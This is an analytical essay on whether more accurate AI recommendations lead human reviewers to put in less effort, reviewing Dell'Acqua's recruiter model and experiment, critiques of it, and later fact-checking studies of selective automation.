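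| Precision *a* | AI right on its own | Candidates examined | Catch rate | Final errors | Recruiter's cost per candidate (effort plus errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.100 |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 96% | 1.0% | 0.090 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 87.5% | 1.6% | 0.056 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 20% | 82% | 1.1% | 0.031 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 79% | 0.7% | 0.016 |

The final error rate peaks at about 1.6%, when the AI alone is right roughly 85% of the time. Between *a* = 2 and *a* = 3, the AI's error rate halves but the share of its mistakes that the recruiter misses triples, from 4% to 12.5%, so the recruiter misses more errors in total. At the next step, the AI's error rate halves again and the share missed rises only to 18%, so the recruiter misses fewer errors in total.

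The extra errors come entirely from the recruiter's response to the better AI. If the recruiter still examined everyone with a signal between 0.1 and 0.9 after the AI improved to *a* = 3, they would examine 73% of candidates and make errors on only 0.1%. Moving the cut-offs to 0.25 and 0.75 avoids about 32 examinations per 100 candidates, worth 3.2, and adds about 1.5 errors, worth 1.5, so the recruiter is better off by about 1.7.

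The recruiter in this example always gains from a better AI. For any cut-off *c*, the cost per candidate is *C*(1 − *c*)^*a* + (1 − *C*)*c*^*a*, and both terms shrink as *a* grows. Even with the old cut-offs, the recruiter would be better off, and would change them only to reduce the cost further.

The better AI hurts people who suffer from errors without sharing the effort, such as good candidates whom the recruiter wrongly rejects. An employer who pays for the recruiter's time can lose too. Suppose it bears the full cost of the effort, and each error costs it *k* times what it costs the recruiter. Going from *a* = 2 to *a* = 3 saves the employer about 0.039 per candidate in effort and adds about 0.0056*k* in errors, so it is worse off if *k* is more than 7. Going from *a* = 2 to *a* = 4 would leave it worse off only if *k* were more than about 54.

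### Examinations that can be wrong

Dell'Acqua assumed perfect examinations to keep the mathematics simple, and said that with imperfect ones the curve would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped. If an examination in the worked example gives the right answer 95% of the time, whatever the AI's signal, it must still improve the recruiter's chances by ten percentage points to be worth making. The recruiter now examines only candidates on whom the AI has less than an 85% chance of being right.

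When examinations fail one time in 20, final errors are 5.0% with a worthless AI, 5.8% at *a* = 2, 4.2% at *a* = 3 and 2.4% at *a* = 4. Accuracy dips slightly and then climbs well above its starting point, which gives the J. The step from *a* = 2 to *a* = 3 now lowers errors, whereas it raised them by more than half when examinations were perfect. A better AI can still increase errors in this version, but only when it replaces one that is little better than guessing.

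A dip in decision quality remains because the recruiter accepts some recommendations that are less reliable than an examination would be. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives the same behaviour from a simple model in which people weigh accuracy against effort. In that model, a rational person may follow an AI even when their own judgement would be more accurate, because the gain isn't worth the work.

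A better AI can again do harm under other assumptions about stakes and skills. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, also model imperfect checking, but their worker can do the task alone, pass on the AI's work unchecked, or check it first. Access to AI never makes the worker worse off, because the worker can ignore it, but it can make the institution worse off, because a failure harms the institution more than the worker. In their main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Raising the AI's success rate to 70% hurts an institution whose workers do the task efficiently but are bad at spotting the AI's mistakes, because some of them stop doing the task themselves and pass on the AI's work unchecked.

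Huang and colleagues use one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases to illustrate how to fit their model to data. Working alone, the clinician got every finding right in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases but took about a third less time. The AI alone got 14 cases right. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the AI made the clinician less accurate, but someone who counts only errors and someone who also counts time could disagree about whether the AI helped.

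### All-or-nothing effort and visible doubt

The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model can either examine a candidate and become certain or not examine them at all. If the AI makes the recruiter 89% sure, the recruiter examines the candidate and becomes 100% sure. If a slightly better AI makes the recruiter 91% sure, the recruiter stops at 91%. The result would be different for a recruiter who could gather evidence a little at a time and stopped on becoming 95% sure. A better AI would start this recruiter closer to 95%, and the recruiter would still end up at least 95% sure.

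Results depend on how a model defines the cost of effort. According to *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt found that an AI's predictions never make decisions worse in a model with two possible states of the world, two possible actions, and a cost of effort that depends on how much uncertainty the effort removes. The 2026 paper finds that AI advice can do harm in more general decision problems with a wider family of effort costs.

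*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) also lets effort vary gradually, but the worker must choose it before knowing whether the AI has worked this time. Output is a function *f*(*x*) of the combined input *x* from the worker and the AI, and the return on extra input shrinks at the rate −*f*″(*x*)/*f*′(*x*). Making the AI more capable when it works, without making it work more often, raises average output if that rate falls with *x*, but at first lowers it if the rate rises with *x*. The drop disappears if the worker can judge each AI output perfectly before deciding how much effort to add, but it can persist if that judgement is unreliable.

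Dell'Acqua's recruiter can partly judge the AI's recommendations, because the strength of the signal shows how doubtful each one is. At *a* = 5, the recruiter catches 79% of the AI's mistakes by examining only the most doubtful 10% of candidates. If the AI showed only "interview" or "reject", then with *C* = 0.1 the recruiter would examine everyone when the AI was wrong more than 10% of the time and nobody when it was wrong less often. The final decisions would contain no errors at *a* = 3, but they would be wrong for 6.25% of candidates at *a* = 4, more than five times as many as when the recruiter can see the signal's strength.

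In one of Aouad and colleagues' examples, output also drops abruptly as the AI's reliability crosses a threshold. Many AI drafts resemble the second version of the recruiter's problem more than the first, because a wrong sentence often sounds as confident as a right one. For such drafts, Dell'Acqua's model may understate how suddenly a better AI can make finished work worse.

A better AI can also make people check more. Suppose only 5% of candidates are good, and an examination still costs 0.1. With a worthless AI, the recruiter rejects everyone without examining them and is wrong about 5% of them. With an AI of precision *a* = 2, some candidates look promising enough to examine. The recruiter examines about 12% of all candidates, and the error rate falls to 2.3%.

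### When people underrate the AI

In the model, *algorithm aversion* means believing that the AI is less precise than it is. Dell'Acqua's second theorem is that this improves joint decisions. A recruiter who has an AI with *a* = 3 but believes that *a* = 2 keeps the old cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, and so makes errors on 0.1% of candidates instead of 1.6%. But the extra examinations raise the cost per candidate from 0.056 to 0.074.

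Dell'Acqua points out that the theorem assumes effort always reveals the truth, which rules out people overruling an AI that is more accurate than they are. If examinations are right only 95% of the time, a recruiter who thinks the *a* = 3 AI is worthless will examine everyone and be wrong about 5% of them, compared with 4.2% for a recruiter who knows how good it is. A milder misjudgement, such as believing that *a* = 2, would still reduce errors to 3.4%.

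The theorem also fails when good candidates are rare enough, even if examinations are perfect. In the example where 5% are good, a recruiter who thinks the *a* = 2 AI is worthless goes back to rejecting everyone without an examination, and errors rise from 2.3% to 5%. Huang and colleagues also find a mixed effect in their model, where underrating the AI reduces both the losses and the gains it causes.

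All of these calculations cover one decision at a time. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with a fixed number of hours to divide among projects. Each project takes a fixed time to set up, then the AI attempts it and the worker reviews the result. Reviewing a project for longer makes it more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The table applies their formulas to an AI that succeeds 39% of the time on its own and projects that each take one hour to set up.

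| Worker's situation | Hours of review per project | Projects that succeed | Successes per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 | 68% | 32 |
| AI, judged correctly | 0.36 | 58% | 42 |
| AI, thought worthless | 1.15 | 81% | 38 |
| AI, thought to need no review | 0 | 39% | 39 |

Underrating the AI makes each project more likely to succeed, as Dell'Acqua's theorem would suggest, but it lowers the number of successes because the worker completes fewer projects. Qi and Wang prove that a worker who judges the AI correctly never produces fewer successes when the AI improves. If the worker overrates it enough, a better AI can lower the number of successes, even below what the worker would achieve without AI. For example, a worker who stopped reviewing the work of an AI that succeeds 22% of the time would have 22 successes per 100 hours instead of 32.

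Even a worker who judges the AI correctly has a higher failure rate with it (42%) than without it (32%). The worker's policy is still the best one in the model because the worker loses only time when a project fails. A client who receives a failed project may prefer more careful review. The firm may too, because it pays for the AI on every project, including those that fail. Qi and Wang find that the firm can therefore earn more when its workers somewhat underrate the AI.

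## The recruiter experiment of 2022

Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters to test the prediction that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. Recruiters with the better of two imperfect AIs spent much less time on each application than those with the worse one, but about as long as those with no AI. Recruiters with the better AI got about as many decisions right as those with the worse one. These results are too weak to prove that people stop thinking when an AI gets good, though writers on AI often cite the experiment as proof.

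### How the experiment worked

Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters through an online freelancing platform. All of them had at least a year's experience, and 89% were based in the United States. The advertisement presented the work as screening applicants for a large organisation, so the recruiters had reason to treat it as an ordinary job. Each earned their usual rate for one hour, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

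The recruiters had to decide whom to interview for a software engineering job, judging candidates only on mathematical ability. They could select as many candidates as they liked. For each candidate, they saw a name and buttons that opened parts of the candidate's biography and CV. The web page measured review effort in two ways, by recording clicks and time spent.

Researchers who study hiring often don't know which decisions were right. Dell'Acqua solved this by building the applications from an OECD survey that tests the skills of working-age people in 24 countries. Each candidate therefore had a real maths score, and a decision to interview was correct if the score was above a set threshold.

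Each recruiter judged 44 applications. They did the first four without AI, as a baseline, and the next eight with whatever AI they had been given. After each of these 12, they learned whether they had been right. They got no feedback on the last 32, and the main results cover only those. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions, but reports consistent results with them included.

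The experiment randomly assigned 45 or 46 recruiters to each of four groups. One group had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Their instructions stated the AI's accuracy, which was given as "more than 99%" for the perfect one. Both imperfect AIs came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict maths ability from the same survey. The 85% AI was the most accurate of those programs, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones. The perfect AI reported the correct answer instead of predicting it. All three gave a recommendation about a candidate, not a document whose claims a recruiter could check one by one.

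### Time, clicks and accuracy

Each group's figure in the table is the no-AI average plus the group's estimated difference from the no-AI group. The estimates adjust for the recruiters' characteristics, the application, and its place in the sequence.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
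| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 10 seconds longer on each application than recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 1.4 seconds less than those with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recruiters therefore put in less effort with the better AI than with the worse one, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p below 0.01).

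These results differ from the formal model's main case, in which the no-AI group spends the most time and the perfect-AI group almost none. The perfect-AI group spent nearly 19 seconds on each application and clicked as often as the no-AI group, despite knowing that the AI was almost never wrong.

The slowdown with the 75% AI therefore needs explaining. Recruiters who expected mistakes may have thought harder about each candidate. Disagreeing with a recommendation may also take time, and the recruiters with this AI disagreed far more often. The number of clicks did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so it gives no sign of effort crowd-out, and these recruiters don't seem to have gathered much more information. They mostly spent longer on what they had opened, or left the page open for longer.

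The recruiters with the 75% AI were right one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Judging by that p-value, the true difference could plausibly be anything from four points in favour of the worse AI to two points in favour of the better one. The data therefore don't establish that the better AI led to worse decisions, but they do suggest that recruiters gained very little from its extra accuracy. The 85% AI made two fifths fewer mistakes than the 75% AI, while the recruiters using it made at best slightly fewer than the other group.

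The case that recruiters did better with the worse AI depends on the confidence-weighted score. After each decision, recruiters rated their confidence on a five-step scale. A correct decision scored from 6 (not confident at all) to 10 (extremely confident), and a wrong decision scored from 5 (not confident at all) down to 1 (extremely confident). The difference in this score between the two AIs has a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment for experience and accuracy on the first four applications.

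This score rewards confidence as well as accuracy. If someone is right three times out of four, each extra step of confidence gains a point on three decisions and loses a point on the fourth, so the average rises by half a point. At the recruiters' typical level of confidence, changing a wrong decision to a right one adds about seven points, so the one-percentage-point gap in correct decisions explains about 0.07 of the 0.21 difference between the groups. The rest would be explained if recruiters with the 75% AI rated their confidence just over a quarter of a step higher on average. People might well feel more confident after spending 60% longer on a decision. They might also have become better at knowing when to be confident, which would be a real improvement, but the averages aren't enough to tell the two apart.

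### A reconstructed catch rate

Dell'Acqua reports how often recruiters followed the AI, but not what share of its mistakes they caught. That share can be estimated because each decision had only two options, so overturning a recommendation was right exactly when the AI was wrong.

Let *A* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong recommendations that recruiters overturned, and *d* the share of its correct recommendations that they overturned. Then

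accuracy = *A*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *A*)*c*

follow rate = *A*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *A*)(1 − *c*)

Subtracting the second from the first removes *d*:

accuracy − follow rate = (1 − *A*)(2*c* − 1)

The results for the perfect AI are consistent with this. When *A* = 1, accuracy and the follow rate should be equal, and they are nearly equal, at 84.8% and 84.9%.

For the 85% AI, accuracy exceeds the follow rate by half a percentage point, which gives a catch rate of about 52%. For the 75% AI, the gap is 22.3 points, which gives a catch rate of about 95%. The next table applies these calculated rates to 100 recommendations.

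| Per 100 recommendations (calculated) | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, recruiter overturned it | 23.7 | 7.8 | 0 |
| AI wrong, recruiter followed it | 1.3 | 7.2 | 0 |
| AI right, recruiter overturned it | 23.3 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Wrong final decisions | 24.6 | 25.6 | 15.2 |

On these figures, more AI mistakes got past recruiters when the AI was better, because the share they missed rose about ninefold while the AI's error rate fell by only two fifths. This would be much stronger evidence for the falling-asleep account than anything in the published results.

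However, a 95% catch rate is hard to believe. If recruiters had ignored the 75% AI, been right 75.4% of the time, and made mistakes unrelated to the AI's, they would still have agreed with it on 63% of candidates. They agreed with it on only 53%. People often misjudge the same candidates that a program does, which should make agreement more common.

A likely explanation is that the AI was right less than 75% of the time on the 32 scored applications. If its accuracy there was 70%, the catch rate would be 87%. If it was 63%, the catch rate would be 80%, and recruiters would have missed about seven of the AI's mistakes per 100 recommendations, the same as with the better AI. The catch rate for the 85% AI is about half at any plausible accuracy. Sampling error could change either group's rate by roughly another ten points.

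So the catch rate was probably much lower with the better AI, but this needn't mean that recruiters paid less attention, because the two AIs also made different mistakes. The best of about 400 programs probably went wrong mainly on candidates whose details would mislead almost anyone, while two middling programs would also have got some easier candidates wrong. A recruiter who paid the same attention to both AIs would therefore catch a larger share of the worse one's mistakes.

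The calculation also shows that escaped errors were a minority of the wrong decisions. With the 85% AI, recruiters let through about seven of its mistakes per 100 recommendations and added about 18 of their own by overturning correct ones. The usual way of calculating escaped errors assumes that reviewers add no mistakes, which was false here. These recruiters rejected a quarter of the AI's recommendations, so "mindlessly following" describes them poorly. Even recruiters with the perfect AI rejected 15%.

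Dell'Acqua also tried to estimate whether following the AI more often made recruiters less accurate. Recruiters received the better AI at random, and those who received it followed it more, so Dell'Acqua used instrumental variables to attribute the resulting difference in accuracy to following the AI. The estimated effect was a fall of about one point on the ten-point confidence-weighted scale (p below 0.10), with no clear effect on the share of correct decisions.

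This works only if the better AI affected accuracy solely by making people follow it more, but it also gave them better recommendations. The estimate is close to the 0.21-point gap in scores divided by the 0.21 gap in follow rates, so it restates the main comparison and adds little evidence. A recruiter who followed the 85% AI every time would have been right about 85% of the time, so following it less cannot have been the way to do better overall.

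### Experience and practice

Dell'Acqua found that the advantage of the worse AI came from experienced recruiters. In a survey after the task, about seven in ten recruiters agreed that they had considerable experience in recruitment. The figures below compare their share of correct decisions with that of the others.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced (113 recruiters) | 73.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
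| Less experienced (49 recruiters) | 69.9% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% |

Experienced recruiters did two points better with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, while less experienced recruiters did two points worse. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experts thinking for themselves, which helps when the AI is poor and hurts when it is perfect. That is plausible, but there were only about a dozen less experienced recruiters in each group, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The paper's statement that experienced recruiters did worse with the 85% AI is true of their improvement over working without AI, but they were still right more often than less experienced recruiters with the same AI.

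The pattern was similar for previous experience with AI advice. Recruiters who had used it in hiring before spent 16 seconds longer on each application with the 75% AI than with no AI, while the others spent seven seconds longer. Accuracy also rose more for those who had used it before, by 4.6 points compared with 1.9. These comparisons are again based on few people.

The results give little support to the claim in the paper's abstract that recruiters with the 75% AI learned to work with it better and improved. Their advantage over the no-AI group was 3.3 percentage points in the first 16 scored applications and 3.1 in the last 16. Accuracy in the no-AI group rose from 70.9% to 73.8% over the same period, so any improvement was not specific to working with an AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI kept their small advantage while the extra time they spent per application fell from 12.5 seconds to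 7.8, so they may have learned to get the same benefit from less effort.

These results do not resemble the vigilance decrement, in which people detect less the longer they watch. The 32 scored applications took 20 to 30 seconds each, or 11 to 16 minutes in total, which is probably too short for a decrement to appear. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a reviewer performs after several hours.

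### Jason Collins's objections

Jason Collins (2024) pointed out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the 85% AI would have been right about 85% of the time on its own, while recruiters who had its help were right only 74.4% of the time. Recruiters with the 75% AI did about as well as that AI would have done alone. Collins concluded that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

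The other results support this. Recruiters with a perfect AI were right 84.8% of the time, so they only matched what the 85% AI could have done alone. Collins could not tell whether the AI would also have outscored them on the confidence-weighted measure, but someone who accepted every recommendation of the 85% AI and always claimed to be extremely confident would have scored 8.65, well above any group in the experiment.

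A recruiter who disagreed with the 85% accurate AI should usually have deferred to it. If a recruiter working alone is right 72.3% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's, that AI is right in 68% of their disagreements. The 75% accurate AI is right in only 53%, so deferring to it makes little difference.

The paper does not give the formula for the bonus, but if it rose in proportion to correct decisions, accepting everything the 85% AI recommended would also have earned recruiters more. They would have made about $17 with almost no work, compared with about $14.90 for recruiters who had that AI and examined the applications. On that view, their mistake was trusting themselves too much, and checking less would have been sensible. The formal model's result that underrating the AI improves decisions doesn't apply to these recruiters, because their examinations were less reliable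 than either AI.

Collins's objection refutes the idea that a firm should have used the worse AI for this task. It does not affect the finding about time, and it depends on the recruiters having nothing to add to the AI's judgment. They judged candidates from the same kind of survey information as the programs, and the programs used it better. Dell'Acqua's argument is about work where people know something the AI does not, or can spot applicants who have written their CVs to fool it. A lawyer can find out for certain whether a cited case exists by opening it, so a lawyer who stops opening cases loses a way to check the AI that these recruiters never had.

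Research on when people and AI do better together is mixed. A meta-analysis of 370 measured effects by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), described in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found that the benefit of combining them depends on the person's ability, the AI's ability and the type of task. The recruiter experiment tested one case, in which the AI was more able than the person.

Collins also objected that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had performed "very well", that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates it selected, and that it made "a few" mistakes. Recruiters with the 75% AI read "well", "pleased" and "some" instead. Collins suspected that the numbers had no effect but that some of the words might have. If so, a firm might keep people alert by describing a good AI less warmly, without making it worse.

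The eight practice applications let recruiters see for themselves how good their AI was, but eight is too few to answer this objection. An AI that is 85% accurate makes 1.2 mistakes in eight recommendations on average, and one that is 75% accurate makes two. About two thirds of recruiters with the better AI would have seen at most one mistake, but so would more than a third of those with the worse AI. Most of what recruiters knew about their AI's accuracy must have come from the description. An employer who introduces a better AI will probably praise it more, so the combined effect of accuracy and praise is still of practical interest, though it doesn't show which of the two the employer should change.

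Collins's last objection was that the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups was small, and that its p-value only just reached the usual threshold of 0.05 on one of the two measures. Collins guessed that this difference would not replicate, but was more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

Dell'Acqua reports registering both measures, along with the hypotheses and main analyses, before contacting any recruiter. That makes it less likely that he chose the favourable measure after seeing the results. But two main measures still give two chances of a striking result, and the registration was under embargo when Collins wanted to check it. The difference in time is much harder to dismiss. The extra time recruiters spent with the 75% AI was about three and a half times its standard error. It appeared in both halves of the task and among both experienced and inexperienced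 recruiters, though the estimate for inexperienced recruiters was less precise.

### How the result grew in retelling

The experiment reached a wide audience through *Co-Intelligence*, a book by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School. In an extract titled *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, Mollick (2024) wrote that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the 85% AI were right slightly more often than those with no AI (74.4% against 72.3%), although that difference could be due to chance.

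Mollick also wrote that these recruiters became less skilled in their own judgement and missed some brilliant applicants. The experiment measured neither. Recruiters judged applications without AI only at the start, so nobody could compare their unaided judgement before and after using it. The accuracy measures count rejecting a good candidate and inviting a weak one as the same kind of mistake. Recruiters also rejected 26% of the 85% AI's recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they "blindly followed" it.

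On the same page, Mollick describes an experiment with nearly 800 management consultants in which AI did leave people worse off on one task, chosen so that the AI would get it wrong. Consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, and those with AI only 60% to 70% of the time. That result shows the effect of AI when it fails, whereas the recruiters' figures are averages over a series of mostly correct recommendations. An AI can make people worse on the cases it gets wrong and still improve their results overall.

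Other writers have repeated the error. Welty's *The pitfalls of over-reliance on AI* quotes the claim about "no AI at all" from Mollick's newsletter. The Human Shift's *Are You Falling Asleep at the Wheel?*, which draws on the book, describes three groups of recruiters instead of four. It leaves out the group with the perfect AI, which did better than any other and was ten points more accurate than the group with the 85% AI. Without that group, readers could easily conclude that accuracy falls as AI improves.

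In April 2026, HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* called the results "clear and striking" and reported that recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. The averages differ in that direction, but the piece leaves out how uncertain the difference is. It also says that the recruiters with the 75% AI stayed vigilant by verifying the AI's claims. They spent more time but did not open significantly more of each application.

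### Publication and replication

The study does not appear to have been published in a journal. Dell'Acqua circulated it as a working paper in 2022, and the last chapter of the Columbia University dissertation *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022) is also about keeping people engaged when they work with AI. Two later journal articles still list the study as a working paper. Dell'Acqua co-wrote one of them, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reports the experiment with consultants. The other, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, appeared in *Management Science* and has references as recent as 2026.

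There does not seem to be a direct replication of the recruiter experiment. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports a related experiment in which people tried to detect lies in written discussions. They could consult an AI adviser of inferior, average or superior accuracy, and how much they knew about the AI also varied. But they chose whether to ask for advice, whereas the recruiters received a recommendation for every candidate.

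A useful replication would vary the AI's accuracy and how favorably it is described separately, as Collins suggested. It would also need to record whether each recommendation was right and whether the recruiter overturned it, to directly measure the share of mistakes that recruiters catch. If the more accurate and less accurate AIs made some of the same mistakes, the replication would show whether people overlook more of them when they expect fewer.

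## Experiments on whether reviewers respond to confidence, cost and stakes, 2023 to 2026

The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was on average, but not which of its recommendations were doubtful. A reviewer who knows which are doubtful can check those and skip the rest. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested whether people do this. They paid participants to check facts with an AI that gave a probability for every statement. Participants checked less when the AI was confident, which reduced their accuracy only slightly. They lost more accuracy by trusting their own findings too much.

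Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. In July 2024, 1,501 people from an online panel judged 30 statements each, and in September another 2,000 judged 40 each. About 65% of the statements were true. The screen showed the statement, the AI's probability that it was true, and a link to a Google search on the subject. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, and accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning another $20. The researchers measured review effort by time spent, clicks on the search link, and whether participants said they had used an outside source.

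The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated its answers, so that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. They explained this to participants and tested their understanding of it.

### Accuracy at each level of AI confidence

The analysis uses a function, V(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability *x* that it is true. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. When the AI was unsure (*x* = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, so their own research helped. They were more accurate than the AI when *x* was between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow it.

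V(*x*) counts the AI's mistakes that people corrected plus its correct answers that they kept. Unlike a catch rate, it falls when people overturn a correct answer.

The shape of V(*x*) determines whether a better AI can make people less accurate. A better AI gives more probabilities near 0 and 1 and fewer in the middle, while the average stays the same. If V(*x*) is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), spreading the probabilities out cannot lower average accuracy. The July results fit that shape. People were right about 73% of the time at *x* = 0.24 and 79% at *x* = 0.81, an average of 76%. If a vaguer AI had rated both kinds of statement about 0.53, people would have been right only about 63% of the time.

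Dell'Acqua's formal model, in which examinations are always correct, implies a different pattern, where a better AI can lower accuracy. Suppose an examination costs 0.1, and an AI rates two candidates 0.85 each while a better one rates them 0.75 and 0.95. The recruiter examines both candidates with the first AI but only the first candidate with the better one, so average accuracy falls from 100% to 97.5%. The fact-checkers had less accuracy to lose, because they were often wrong even when they researched a statement. A better AI is most likely to do harm where checking is laborious but very reliable, as when a lawyer opens a cited case.

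This reasoning assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability on the screen, not on which AI produced it or how often that AI is confident. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by using the July results to predict accuracy under the September arrangements, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points. The assumption failed slightly when people worked without the AI's probability. They were right 68.9% of the time instead of the predicted 67.3%, probably because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easier for people.

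### Less effort and too much self-confidence

In September, participants judged some statements with the AI's probability and others knowing only what share of all the statements were true.

| | Without AI probability | With AI probability | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an outside source | 69.4% | 63.0% | −9% |
| Clicked the search link | 41.8% | 37.2% | −11% |
| Seconds per statement | 48.3 | 44.6 | −8% |

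People saved most of this time when the AI was confident. Showing them the probability reduced their time by seven seconds when it was above 0.75, four seconds when it was below 0.25, and only one second when it was in between. In July, people took about 40% less time when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when it was completely unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much this drop in effort reduced the accuracy people would have had using only their own evidence. The reduction was only 0.1 percentage points overall, but 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated below 0.25. The estimate assumes that the three measures capture every relevant change in effort, so it would miss a participant who kept the page open for as long as before but read it less attentively.

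People saved time where a check was least likely to change the answer. This is good evidence for satisficing, because a general lapse of attention would not produce that pattern. They could have saved more, since they still spent over half as long on statements with full AI confidence as on statements with none.

July's participants overrated the evidence they found in their own research, which fits neither satisficing nor vigilance failure. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants would have been right 1.7 percentage points more often if they had given their own evidence its proper weight, out of a possible gain of 2.2 points from reasoning perfectly. Correcting their view of the AI's evidence would have added only 0.1 points, so they did not particularly distrust the AI. In an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues,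 radiologists discounted the AI but did not overrate themselves, so professionals may go wrong in a different way.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, also found underuse of AI. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, while wrong AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the share of missed opportunities rose to 64.5%, which suggests that reviewers struggle to catch mistakes they would have made themselves.

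### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

If people make confident AI answers worse, an organisation can use *selective automation*, which means letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sending only the rest to people. The table gives the September results. The times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody looked at.

| Who decides | Correct | Seconds of human time per statement |
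|---|---|---|
| Person, without AI probability | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| Person, with AI probability | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI if confident, otherwise person without AI probability | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| AI if confident, otherwise person with AI probability | 74.9% | 20.0 |

People who judged every statement with the AI's help did slightly worse than the AI alone. Selective automation, in which people judged only the cases the AI was unsure about, did better than both and took less than half as much human time as having people judge everything. Showing people the AI's probability on those uncertain cases made no detectable difference, since a probability near one half tells them little. When people judged everything, a three-level signal worked as well as exact probabilities, with 72.5% correct. A coarse warning about which drafts are doubtful may therefore be enough.

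In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues projected what would happen with a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol. They collected its probabilities for 5,000 of the statements and combined them with the V(*x*) they had estimated in July 2024.

| Projected share correct | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Person judges everything, with AI probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
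| Selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Statements sent to people under selective automation | 45.5% | 13.9% |

In the projection, people make fewer errors with the better AI than with the older one, so there is no dip like the one in Dell'Acqua's model. But having people judge every statement raises GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and lowers Sol's by 3.4. Even under selective automation, people add only 0.3 or 0.4 points to Sol's accuracy.

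Nobody has run the experiment with Sol, so the projection assumes that people who see "95%" from a 2026 model react as others did to "95%" from GPT-4o. They might react differently after months of seeing a model proved right. Mistakes in the answer key also make Sol look less accurate than it is. When the researchers audited 20 of its apparent errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels. If those 20 are typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, and people can add even less to its accuracy.

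### How far this contradicts the recruiter study

Agarwal and colleagues contrast their modest fall in effort with a fall of nearly 40% among Dell'Acqua's recruiters. But the 40% is the gap in time between recruiters with the better and the worse of two imperfect AIs, while Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking figures compare seeing an AI's assessment with not seeing one. The nearest equivalent in Dell'Acqua's experiment is the gap between recruiters with the better AI and those with none, which was small and uncertain. The accuracy advantage of the worse AI was also small and uncertain. The experiments therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest.

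The fact-checkers could see how doubtful each case was, so they could check less where there was less doubt, whereas the recruiters had to reduce their effort on good and bad recommendations alike. Reduced checking may therefore be much less harmful when an AI shows its uncertainty. Neither experiment tested an AI that is almost never wrong but still needs checking; GPT-4o got about a quarter of the statements wrong.

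*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) also varied the quality of the AI and measured time. People looked for information in videos, either unaided or with an AI that was helpful or deceptive. AI help generally saved time. People with the deceptive AI took 1.5% longer than unaided people on short videos, but 24% less time on long ones. The paper suggests that some participants became suspicious and spent time verifying the answers. A satisficer should respond to finding mistakes in this way. The difference between short and long videos is also consistent with satisficing, since a long video takes more time to check, but other features of the longer task could explain it too.

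### Making checks cheaper

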